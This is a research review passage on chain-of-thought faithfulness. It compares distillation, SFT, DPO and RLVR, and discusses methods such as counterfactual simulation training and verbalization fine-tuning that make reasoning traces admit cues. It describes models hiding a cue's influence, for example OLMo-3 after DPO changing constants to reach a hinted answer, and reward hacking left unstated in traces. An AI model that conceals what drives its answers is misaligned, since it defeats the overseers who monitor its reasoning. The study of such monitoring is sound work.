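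### Which parts of a response determine the answer

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim in favour of RLVR in *Correlation or Causation*. They divide an exchange with a reasoning model into four parts: the instruction, the thinking (the long trace that comes first), the reasoning steps (the tidier solution that follows) and the answer. Older models skip the thinking, so their exchanges have three parts. The researchers change one part, keep the others fixed and have the model answer again. They either replace the thinking or the steps with random reasoning, or add a remark to the instruction such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong.

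They measure the effect of each change as a share of the largest possible fall in accuracy:

$$E = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, replacing R1's steps on three-digit multiplication cut its accuracy from 99.0 to 65.2 percent, an effect of 34.1 percent. If an effect is statistically significant, they count that part as a cause of the answer. This gives four possible causal structures:

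| Structure | Does random reasoning change the answer? | Does a wrong suggestion change the answer? | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | Real reasoning (the ideal) |
| Common cause | No | Yes | Explaining an answer already chosen |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| Isolation | No | No | Recalling a memorised answer |

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4, which has no separate thinking, and for R1. ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA are tests of logical reasoning.

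| Task | GPT-4, unchanged | Steps replaced | Wrong suggestion | R1, unchanged | Thinking replaced | Steps replaced | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit addition | 99.8 | 99.4 | 82.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 27.8 | 97.8 |
| Three-digit multiplication | 81.6 | 4.0 | 84.8 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 65.2 | 98.2 |
| ProofWriter | 70.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 88.7 |
| FOLIO | 68.6 | 63.7 | 67.1 | 79.9 | 78.4 | 63.7 | 79.4 |
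| LogiQA | 68.8 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 74.0 | 81.2 |

GPT-4 could add large numbers regardless of what the steps contained, but it needed the steps to multiply. It formed the ideal causal chain on two of six tasks, and R1 formed it on five. Across all the models, those without thinking formed the chain on 30 percent of tasks, three distilled students of R1 on 50 percent, and R1 and QwQ-32B on 83 percent. The researchers describe QwQ, a Qwen model, as trained almost entirely by RLVR, and they conclude that RLVR strengthens the causal chain and distillation does not.

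The thinking column is less reassuring. Developers most want to monitor the thinking, but replacing it had no significant effect on R1's answers. The steps stayed in place, so R1 could still read the answer from them. The thinking may have mattered earlier by shaping those steps, but the test can't detect that. The same replacement changed answers on most tasks for QwQ and two of the distilled models.

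### What the distilled models got wrong

In the ideal chain, the answer depends on the written reasoning, and a suggestion does not affect the answer by bypassing that reasoning. The written reasoning affected the answer in 17 of the 18 combinations of distilled model and task, and in 11 of 12 for R1 and QwQ. Whenever a distilled model fell short of the ideal chain, it was because a wrong suggestion also had a significant effect on the answer.

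The suggestion was added to the instruction while the written reasoning stayed the same, so it could only affect the answer directly, not through the reasoning. Such an effect is still a real weakness, but it could be tiny. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, a suggestion had an effect of 2.2 percent on addition, which wasn't significant, and 2.3 percent on multiplication, which was, so only addition counts as ideal. The average effect of a suggestion on this model was 2.5 percent, about half the 5.3 percent for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same base. But both models formed the ideal chain on three tasks, so distillation brought no benefit by that count.

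The labels also depend on the number of questions. GPT-4 lost about five points on FOLIO when its steps were replaced, but the drop wasn't significant with only 204 questions, so the result was labeled "isolation". R1 lost less than seven points on LogiQA, which was significant with 600 questions, so the result was labeled a "causal chain".

Fu and colleagues also ran RLVR themselves, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 2,000 steps. The number of ideal chains rose from one to four out of six, but the average effect of replacing the reasoning fell from 61.2 to 58.7 percent. The improvement came from greater resistance to suggestions, whose average effect fell from 7.5 to 5.5 percent, although their effect on addition rose from 7.2 to 20.4 percent.

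But when RLVR started from the base version of the same model, the effect of replacing the reasoning rose from 41 to 65 percent, averaged from the published figures for the six tasks. Most of the increase came from addition, where the effect rose from 5 to 98 percent. RLVR therefore made answers depend more on written reasoning in tasks where the model had seldom used it, and changed little where the model already relied on it. Yu and colleagues' results on when selection strengthens dependence fit this pattern.

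### Distilled models that can't answer without a trace

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that distilled models rely heavily on their reasoning traces. They asked each model for an answer before it had written any reasoning, and again afterwards. Distilled models changed their answer 65 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for models trained with reinforcement learning.

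The two studies probably disagree because they used different tasks and baselines. The choice of models can't be the reason, since both studies tested several of the same ones, including QwQ and three distilled models. Fu and colleagues used arithmetic and formal logic, where written steps often help. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mostly chose questions on which earlier research had found little benefit from reasoning. They also compared a full trace with no trace, and the distilled models did very badly without one. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without a trace and then with one.

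| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87 → 86 | 84 → 87 | 19 → 86 |
| StrategyQA | 69 → 78 | 73 → 81 | 47 → 78 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 87 → 82 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 86 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 40 → 93 | 37 → 80 |

CommonsenseQA has five options, so the distilled model's 19 percent is no better than guessing. The score is probably this low because the model has learned always to write a long trace first and often fails when a prompt makes it skip that step. A loss of common sense is less likely, since the model answered 86 percent of the LSAT reading questions correctly without writing a trace. If its first answer is a random choice among five, it will differ from the final answer 80 percent of the time, regardless of how the model reaches the final one.

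So the 65 percent figure partly measures how badly distilled models answer directly. In one sense they still depend on their traces, but the figure is weak evidence about whether a distilled model would ignore its trace on questions it can answer directly. On the LSAT reading questions, where the distilled model's shortcut worked, the trace didn't improve its accuracy. QwQ's large gain in analytical reasoning shows that a model trained by reinforcement learning can also need its trace when the problem is hard enough.

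Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer as the trace grew. In distilled models, this probability often jumped near the end, frequently at the last step. They suggest this shows the whole trace was necessary, but the jump could also mean the model took its answer from the last line.

The two studies are therefore mostly compatible. Both found that written reasoning affects the answers of distilled models. Fu and colleagues also found that a suggestion can sometimes bypass that reasoning and affect the answer, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that these models often can't answer without written reasoning. Neither study shows that imitation made a model's answers independent of the reasoning it wrote.

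A third comparison, in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used the model's internal activations to estimate at each step whether it had reached the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the trace yet. It covered ordinary Qwen2.5 models and the R1 students built on the same architecture, at three sizes. Average agreement between the two signals was 0.724 for the ordinary model and 0.719 for the student at 7 billion parameters, 0.501 and 0.557 at 14 billion, and 0.663 and 0.557 at 32 billion, so distillation had no consistent effect. Agreement varied far more with the choice of test, and the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.897 on one and 0.044 on another.

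### Admitting the influence of a cue

The results on disclosure are clearer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ran the standard cue test on multiple-choice questions. They counted a trace as disclosing the cue only if it attributed the model's switched answer to the cue.

When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, R1 acknowledged its influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same base. The rate was 47 percent for Qwen's reasoning model, 68 percent for Google's, and at most 13 percent for models without reasoning training. Rates were lower for less obvious cues. In one test, a black square marked the correct option in every worked example and a possibly wrong option in the real question. R1 acknowledged following the square 25 percent of the time. When the user asked "Are you sure?",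 almost no model acknowledged that the question had changed its answer.

These reasoning models write traces two to five times as long as the other models' traces, so they might mention cues more often just because they mention more things overall. Chua and Evans also scored whether models claimed to follow cues that hadn't changed their answers, and the reasoning models still scored better on most cues.

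They suggest that rewarding only correct answers encourages disclosure, because writing down relevant considerations helps a model weigh them. But their results for a distilled model show that a model can also learn to disclose by imitating another model's reasoning, without being rewarded for correct answers itself. Llama-70B-Instruct almost never admitted the professor's influence, while the version of Llama-70B that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces did so 48 percent of the time. The transfer was incomplete, since the distilled model admitted following the black square only 9 percent of the time. Smaller distilled models also tended to disclose less.

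Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern with the professor's opinion and with a line of hidden-looking metadata that contained an answer. The scores in the table are corrected for answers that change by chance, and a score of 1 means that the model admitted every influence. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Professor, CommonsenseQA | Professor, GPQA | Metadata, CommonsenseQA | Metadata, GPQA |
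|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The distilled models acknowledged the professor's influence about as often as QwQ did. They acknowledged the metadata's influence less often, and the two small ones almost never did. One possible reason is that imitation teaches a student to discuss the topics its teacher discusses, such as opinions, without teaching a general habit of reporting influences. Another is that small models are worse at detecting what influenced them. The table includes no small model trained by RLVR, which would help distinguish these explanations.

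Whether a trace mentioned the cue also did not reliably indicate whether the answer depended on the trace. In the small distilled models, traces that never mentioned the cue often still raised the probability of the cued answer step by step, so the answer may have depended on a misleading trace. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, the cued answer tended to be likely from the start and to stay likely, so it may not have depended on the trace even when the trace honestly acknowledged the cue.

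Preference training could explain why ordinary chat models disclose so little. Chua and Evans collected pairs of traces from the same reasoning model that gave the same answer, only one of which acknowledged the cue. They asked GPT-4o to rate how well each trace followed the user's instructions. Leaving out ties, it rated the trace that didn't acknowledge the cue higher in 63 to 71 percent of pairs, depending on the reasoning model. A reward based only on the final answer would have scored both traces equally. Choosing the shorter trace also favoured traces that didn't acknowledge the cue. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that companies use.

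### Mislabelled models in a study of step necessity

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, make an even stronger claim for reinforcement learning. They tested 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* is the share that lead to the original answer when shown alone. Their overall score is

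$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

On GSM8K, necessity was 87.5 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, 91.3 percent for a model listed as DeepSeek-R1-32B, 92.5 percent for one listed as DeepSeek-R1-70B, and 8.8 percent for GPT-5.4. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning produces faithful traces.

But the two DeepSeek models, listed in the methods section as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, were distilled from R1 by SFT on its traces. If their scores are right, they are evidence that imitation can produce strong dependence.

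The labels for the closed models are no better documented. The paper classes Grok-4's reasoning mode as trained without reinforcement learning, but notes that its developer, xAI, hasn't disclosed this and that the label is based on the model's behaviour. That makes the argument circular, because Grok-4's low score is then used as evidence that models without such training are unfaithful. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nemotron-Ultra have the same label, and the paper cites no training report for any of these models.

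The o4-mini scores also look wrong. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. Given the review and one sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini returned its original answer 1.6 percent of the time, although guessing would have matched about half the time. Shuffling the sentences of its reasoning changed its answer in 91 percent of cases. Most likely, o4-mini often returned nothing that the software could parse as an answer. A model that failed this way every time would get a perfect score, with a necessity of 100 percent and a sufficiency of zero.

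A model can also score low on sentence removal even though it relies on its reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2 percent of the GSM8K problems when told to answer directly and 96 percent with reasoning, but removing one sentence changed only 1.4 percent of its answers. If a later line repeats an earlier result, removing either one can leave the answer unchanged. Basu and Chakraborty also cite a result that is hard to reconcile with their own conclusion. In an experiment by Han and colleagues, RLVR lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

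### Four stages of OLMo-3

Comparing successive versions of one model avoids differences in size and base model. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot compared four public versions of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: the base model and the versions after SFT, preference training with DPO, and RLVR.

The test used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that the base model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. Dhoot put a wrong answer in a block of metadata before each question and sampled 20 responses at every stage. A judge model decided whether each response followed the wrong answer and, if so, whether the trace concealed its influence.

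- **Base model.** It followed the hint in about one response in ten and had the highest rate of concealment. This says little about honesty, because most of the concealing traces were long, repetitive text that never engaged with the metadata. Some were empty, and others came after the answer.
- **After SFT.** The model followed the hint almost twice as often, but concealment fell to 0.43, the lowest of any stage. In about half the responses that Dhoot examined, the model worked out the right answer, pointed out that the metadata disagreed and then gave in.
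- **After DPO.** It followed the hint slightly less often, and concealment rose above one half. The open doubts disappeared. The model often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that its calculation arrived at the hinted answer, or reinterpreted the question to justify it.
- **After RLVR.** It followed the hint least often of all, while concealment barely moved. When it did give in, it often cited another part of the metadata, such as a success rate, instead of the planted answer.

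Reasoning before answering helped the model resist the hint after SFT and after RLVR, but not after DPO. A smaller test on GPQA showed a similar overall pattern.

Chua and Evans's results would predict the rise in concealment after DPO if the preferred responses tended to leave out cues. The small change after RLVR is also unsurprising, since a reward for correct answers gives no direct reason to admit using a hint. But as with Tülu 3, the comparison can't separate the effect of RLVR from that of the earlier stages. The set of responses being compared also changes. If the model follows hints less often, and the cases that disappear are mostly ones it would have admitted, the concealment rate rises even though the model hides no more than before.

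Dhoot's post doesn't specify who wrote the traces used for SFT or which size or variant of OLMo-3 was tested. Who wrote the traces matters most for the conjecture. If another model wrote them, this is a second case in which imitation increased disclosure, but if they were selected from OLMo-3's own attempts, the result is not evidence about imitation.

### Fine-tuning without reasoning

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports in its abstract that fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness of models' reasoning on average. This isn't evidence that training on externally written reasoning makes models' answers depend less on their stated reasoning, because most of the fine-tuning used only questions and answers. The exception was GSM8K, where the researchers added the worked solutions because training on answers alone hadn't improved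 accuracy.

One study tested the faithfulness of reasoning traces from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by cutting the traces short, replacing later steps with filler and paraphrasing them. Faithfulness fell mainly in the Llama models trained on MedQA (medical exam questions) and CosmosQA (a commonsense reading test), neither of which included reasoning. The Llama model trained on GSM8K, which did include reasoning, was generally more faithful than these two. Fine-tuning had little effect on the GPT models.

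This is expected from the SFT loss. When the target contains no trace, training only strengthens the model's direct computation of the answer from the prompt. A model that is later made to write reasoning has therefore practiced answering without it. One Llama model trained on MedQA responded to a question about an eye infection by repeating, step after step, that the patient had blurry vision and pain. The study is better evidence about training on answers alone than about either kind of reasoning trace.

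### Starting from the same model

The cleanest comparisons are between copies of one base model, one trained by distillation and the other by RLVR. Fu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B this way, using the same collection of mathematics problems for both. They tested the copies on the original problems and on versions with irrelevant additions, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a question that uses neither number. The distilled copy was more accurate on the original problems, but the RLVR copy was more accurate on the altered ones. This suggests that the distilled model was easier to distract. It doesn't show that its answers depended less on its trace, because the irrelevant information could have entered the trace and caused errors in the reasoning there. The researchers didn't repeat their trace replacements on these two models.

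Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, come closer to the comparison needed to test the conjecture. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, either by SFT on the dataset's human-written solutions or by RLVR, with five runs of each. Their main interest was whether the traces stayed readable, so they showed three other models part of a trace without the question and had them predict its final answer. In the last two columns, a negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow than the SFT traces.

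| Base model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after SFT | Difference in legibility | Difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

RLVR made Llama's and Gemma's traces harder to follow, but not Qwen's. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so RLVR mostly taught it to stop after answering, whereas the other two had to find new ways to reason. With only three models, other differences could also explain the result.

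In one example, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and gives a 30 percent discount. The Llama model trained by RLVR wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount and answered 70. The numbers are right, but the words describe the price of the dog, not of grooming it. A monitor could misread such a trace even if the model used every line to reach its answer.

The researchers also prove that SFT limits how far a model can drift from human language, because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of texts. RLVR sets no such limit, because it rewards the answer and leaves the wording of the trace free. The proof concerns the largest possible drift, so it doesn't predict how far models will drift in practice.

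To check whether the models used their traces, Sullivan and Koller replaced each trace with one of similar length from another problem and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. For Llama, it typically fell by 0.6 to 0.7 after RLVR and 0.7 to 0.8 after SFT. When they compared the RLVR models with earlier SFT versions of about the same accuracy, Llama no longer showed a larger fall after SFT. Gemma's results varied widely between runs, and Qwen's falls were between 0.8 and 0.9 after either kind of training.

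Imitating human reasoning therefore didn't make these models noticeably less dependent on their traces than learning from their own attempts did. But the whole trace was replaced, including the last calculation, so we can't tell from this test whether the earlier steps mattered.

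## Experiments that rewrite reasoning to name what influenced the answer

The human-written solutions in Sullivan and Koller's experiment explained the mathematics, not how the model reaches its answers. Some researchers do rewrite reasoning to describe what influenced the model. They find cases where a cue changed the model's answer but the trace omitted it, add the cue's influence to the trace, and train the model on the edited version. If all training on rewritten reasoning taught models to misdescribe themselves, this training should make their traces less accurate about what influenced their answers.

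### Counterfactual Simulation Training

The closest thing to a direct trial is Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), because Hase and Potts compared rewriting with reinforcement learning towards the same faithfulness score. The score comes from their simulator test, which uses a changed version of each question. One round of training has five steps:

1. The researchers take a question with two answer options and add a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key. The changed question is the same one without the cue. In a separate version of the experiment, a language model writes a new, related question instead.
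2. The model answers both questions, reasoning before each answer.
3. The simulator reads the cued question with its trace and answer, then predicts what the model answered without the cue. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without the trace, which shows how much the trace helps.
4. An untrained copy of the model rewrites each unfaithful trace. The researchers keep a rewrite only if it leads the simulator to the right prediction, and they allow ten attempts.
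5. They train the model towards the faithful traces and away from the unfaithful ones, then start the next round, for up to six rounds.

In a typical first round with cues, about 80 percent of the traces are already faithful. The rewriter fixes 90 percent of the rest, so 98 percent of the questions then have a faithful trace to imitate.

For a question *x* with a faithful trace and answer (*c*⁺, *a*⁺) and an unfaithful pair (*c*⁻, *a*⁻), the loss is

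$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log p_\theta(c^{+}, a^{+} \mid x) \; - \; \lambda R \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c^{-}, a^{-} \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss multiplied by a weight *R*, which is 5 when the trace made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. The second term penalises the model for giving probability to the unfaithful trace, with *λ* set to 0.4 and *ε* a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. If the probability covers the whole trace, as the formula indicates, the second term should matter little, because any particular hundred-word trace is already very improbable. Hase and Potts saw little difference between *λ* values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Most of the learning therefore probably comes from imitating faithful traces, many of which were rewritten.

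In one example, the user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it for the morning. The user adds, "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?" OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers yes without this remark and no with it. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its trace and then argued that taking the donut was a minor matter. After training, it argues in the trace that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still answers no, but a reader can now tell from the trace what it would have answered without the remark.

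Hase and Potts write that the first trace didn't mention the user's opinion at all. The version they print does mention it, but not as a reason for the answer.

### Rewriting compared with reinforcement learning

For the experiments with cues, Hase and Potts combine two rates into one score:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}}$$

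A model scores zero if it always reports being influenced or if it never does. On four tests of logic, ethics and law, CST raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points. On SNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected from 12 percent to 87 percent, while its false-alarm rate stayed below 3 percent.

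The comparison with reinforcement learning used MMLU questions with cues and two copies of gpt-oss-120b. One copy wrote one trace per question and trained on rewrites of the unfaithful traces. The reinforcement learning copy wrote eight traces per question and learned from which ones passed or failed the simulator test, with no rewriting.

| | Rewriting | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a score of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
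| Score on cues absent from training | 81% | About 67% |
| Average trace length after training (137 words before) | 133 words | 187 words |

The researchers chose conditions that favoured reinforcement learning. They used a simulator that reasons before it predicts, because most other simulators gave very weak results without rewriting.

A rewriter can supply admissions that the model rarely or never produces itself, much as o3-mini's explanations probably supplied useful steps in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The difference in length has a similar explanation. If longer traces are more likely to mention the cue, reinforcement learning will reward length as well as honesty, whereas a rewriter can add the missing sentence with little change in length.

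Rewriting therefore worked better than selecting for faithfulness. But the trial didn't include the usual kind of RLVR, which selects on answers alone, so we can't tell from it whether a model trained that way would be more or less faithful than one trained on rewritten traces.

### Where the training stopped working

All the cues so far pointed to an answer. Hase and Potts also trained Qwen3-235B on four cues that pointed away from one, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. The score rose only from 53 to 57 percent, compared with 34 to 72 percent for ordinary cues. Hase and Potts suggest that language models handle negation badly. But with two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so the model needed much the same reasoning as with ordinary cues.

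The model scored perfectly on the training questions. It had learned to write the right admissions for questions it had seen, but not to work out when a new question needed one. This looks a lot like the later stages of Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, in which a model memorised facts it couldn't have known. The rewriter could see what the model had answered without the cue, whereas the trained model had to infer that answer.

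Gains were also small in the version with newly written questions. In one example, a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the model must say whether it follows that he is hiking. In the original trace, the model answered no because he might be on a street, so the simulator wrongly predicted a yes when a new question put him on a mountain trail. After training, the model wrote that he might just be standing there, and the simulator correctly predicted another no.

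These improvements raised the simulator's accuracy by about two points on average. On two of the four tests, the simulator improved even without reading the trace, so the model's answers had become easier to predict but its reasoning hadn't become more informative. There was no gain on MMLU. Training with cues didn't help on the newly written questions, or vice versa.

Another variation put the cue only in the changed question, so the model had to describe how it would react to a cue it couldn't see. The trained model guessed which cue to discuss. For example, it might explain in its trace how it would treat a comment marking the correct answer, when the changed question quoted a professor. Hase and Potts think this guessing may explain the small gains on general questions, where the model can't tell which of its many influences the next question will test.

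### Verbalization fine-tuning

An earlier method had another model write the edits. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used verbalization fine-tuning (VFT) to prepare a model for reinforcement learning with a faulty reward. They wanted the model's trace to show when the model had learned to exploit the fault.

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B MMLU questions with and without a cue pointing to a wrong answer. When the cue changed Llama's answer and its reasoning didn't mention this influence, Claude 4 Sonnet edited the reasoning Llama had written *without* the cue. One such question concerned a state law against buying from companies that do business with Cuba. Llama's uncued reasoning concluded that the law was unconstitutional. Claude kept most of the text but added that an earlier response had pointed to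 option B, and changed the conclusion to B. The researchers started from the uncued reasoning because the cue often distorted the version Llama wrote with it.

One copy of Llama was trained on these edits for two kinds of cue, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following seven kinds of cue to the wrong answer. Two other copies went through the same reinforcement learning, one without preparation and one after training to ignore cues. The table shows averages over the five kinds of cue that the edits never covered.

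| Preparation | Admits the cue's influence, before reinforcement learning | After | Responses that follow the cue without admitting it, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three copies ended up following the cues almost every time, and VFT changed only whether their responses disclosed this. When the researchers left three kinds of cue out of the reinforcement learning as well, the VFT model followed those cues without disclosing it in 15 percent of responses, compared with 63 percent for the unprepared model.

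The rise from 43 to 94 percent occurred even though the reward depended only on the answer. Traces that named the cue probably followed it more often, so selection favoured them. The unprepared model seldom wrote such traces and learned to follow the cue without naming it. In this experiment, training on another model's edits led the later selection on answers to produce much more honest reasoning.

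VFT requires researchers to already know some of the cues the model should admit to using. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a method without this requirement. The method infers a description of the reward from the model's attempts and their scores, then trains the model to state that description in its trace. It also relies on selection, since it works only if attempts that state the description earn more reward than those that don't.

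In Hase and Potts's own comparison on gpt-oss-120b, VFT raised the score by 5 points and CST by 27, and VFT caught fewer influenced answers and produced more false alarms than CST. But the comparison used the score that CST trains for, and it left out the reinforcement learning that produced most of VFT's benefit in the original experiment.

### Reporting an influence or reciting an admission

A model trained on thousands of admissions may have learned to report what influenced it, or it may have learned only to add a sentence about deferring to professors when the prompt mentions one. The second case would be a new form of the problem the conjecture describes, because the model would be writing honest-sounding text without knowing what influenced its answer.

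False alarms offer one way to tell these apart, since a model that recites will also report influences that had no effect. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models instructed to acknowledge hints mentioned them every time, but they also reported hints in 68.2 percent of trials that contained none. A test that covers only influenced answers can't detect these false alarms. *CRoS* (2026), which rewards models for traces that affect their answers, measures faithfulness as the share of hint-induced errors where the trace acknowledges the hint, so a model that reported a hint in every trace would score 100 percent.

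CST does well by this standard. A model could follow a simple rule and admit influence whenever its answer agrees with the cue. In Hase and Potts's data, four cues in five pointed to the wrong option. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of questions right without a cue. It would agree with the cue anyway on 26 of every 100 questions: 18 where both are right and 8 where both are wrong. If the cue changed another 35 answers, the rule would catch all 35 but raise 26 false alarms on the remaining 65 questions, a rate of 40 percent. CST's false-alarm rate on SNLI was under 3 percent, so the model must have learned something better than this rule.

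VFT's results are harder to interpret. Before reinforcement learning, when a cue hadn't changed the model's answer, the model correctly did not mention it 97 percent of the time, even for cues outside its VFT data. Balanced accuracy, the average of this figure and the admission rate, was 68 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. It reached 77 percent during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57 as the model began to admit influence almost every time. By then the cue almost always did determine the answer, so these admissions were nearly always true, but a model that had only learned to recite them would behave the same way.

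The wording of the admissions also changed after reinforcement learning. Beforehand, most named both the cued answer and the one that the analysis supported. Afterwards, most were like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which doesn't show what the model would have answered without the hint. Some of this language appeared on questions with no cue. In one trace, the model claimed a bias towards the options listed first, which could be an invention or a true report of an influence nobody had planted.

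Performance on unseen cues is also encouraging, but limited. Hase and Potts's test cues included a classroom memory, a user about to lose a job, and a Ouija board, but all of them push for a particular answer. The poor result with cues that argue against an answer suggests that the skill is narrower than this variety implies. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, got models to admit using cues more often without retraining, by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations. This reduced hidden use of cues while leaving the overall rate of cue use about the same, and it worked even when they built the direction without reference to any specific cue. Models may therefore already have a general tendency to mention influences, which training can strengthen.

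The third kind of evidence is that the answers stayed stable. A simulator that was given only the answers did no better after CST in the cue experiments, and accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points. So the model didn't become predictable just by ignoring cues. But this stability was partly due to how Hase and Potts set the weight *R*. They found that a larger *R* could make the model follow cues more often and a smaller one less often, and they chose 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant.

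Training can also change how a model reaches its answers without changing the answers themselves. The rewriting instructions set out a script that begins with the reasoning the model gave without the cue, then says that the cue has changed the answer, and then gives the new answer. The donut trace follows this script closely. Before training, the user's opinion may have shaped how the model weighed the facts. A model that has learned the script first works out its own answer in writing and then defers to the user. Its admission that the cue changed its answer could be true because training changed the computation to fit the description.

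Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat these as two ways to make a model's self-description match its behaviour, since researchers can change either one. Both are fine for someone monitoring the model, provided the answer depends on the sentence about deferring. Researchers could test this by deleting that sentence. If the model then answered yes to the donut question, the sentence had some influence on the answer, and if it still answered no, the sentence probably had none. Neither Hase and Potts nor Turpin and colleagues edited their trained models' traces in this way.

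### Admissions that don't reach the answer

If a model had learned what influences it, it should be able to report this in more than one place. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models end each answer with a line naming the information they relied on. The researchers repeated each question four times without the suggestion and counted the suggestion as influential if the suggested answer appeared in at most one of those repeats.

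A model trained with their version of VFT reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 when it described influences in its reasoning, but only 0.50 in the final line, which is no better than guessing. The training data also included uncorrected final lines, but leaving them out gave almost the same result, so they don't explain the gap. The model seems to admit influences mainly in the place where it learned to write such admissions. Recitation would produce this pattern, but the model could also have the information and never have learned to put it in its answer.

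Zhou and colleagues then trained models on their own unedited reasoning and answers, changing only the final line to match the measured influence. Balanced accuracy in the final line rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B. As a control, they trained a model on the same lines shuffled between examples, which kept the wording but broke its connection to what had influenced each answer. That model stayed at chance, so the gain in the main experiment must have come from learning which answers depended on the suggestion rather than from practising the wording. The main weakness of the CST and VFT experiments is that they had no such control.

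When an answer agreed with the user's suggestion, the trained models could also tell whether the suggestion had influenced it, which agreement alone doesn't show. But Qwen3-8B still got about one response in six wrong, mostly by confusing agreement with dependence. Models trained only on users' suggestions also became worse at attributing answers to other sources, such as search results.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models can learn about influences on their behaviour that nobody planted. An agent looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to answer yes or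 no when asked whether such an edit would change their behaviour. The models got better at answering these questions for new investigations, and also at answering questions about planted hints, which the training hadn't included.

This is better evidence of self-knowledge than admissions about familiar cues. But the models answered a follow-up question that named the possible cause, which is easier than volunteering it in a trace. Training them to write open explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and more mixed results. CST's gains were 35 points with cues and 2 points on general questions. Karvonen and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that tests with planted hints can overstate progress.

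### Who wrote the edits, and who checked them

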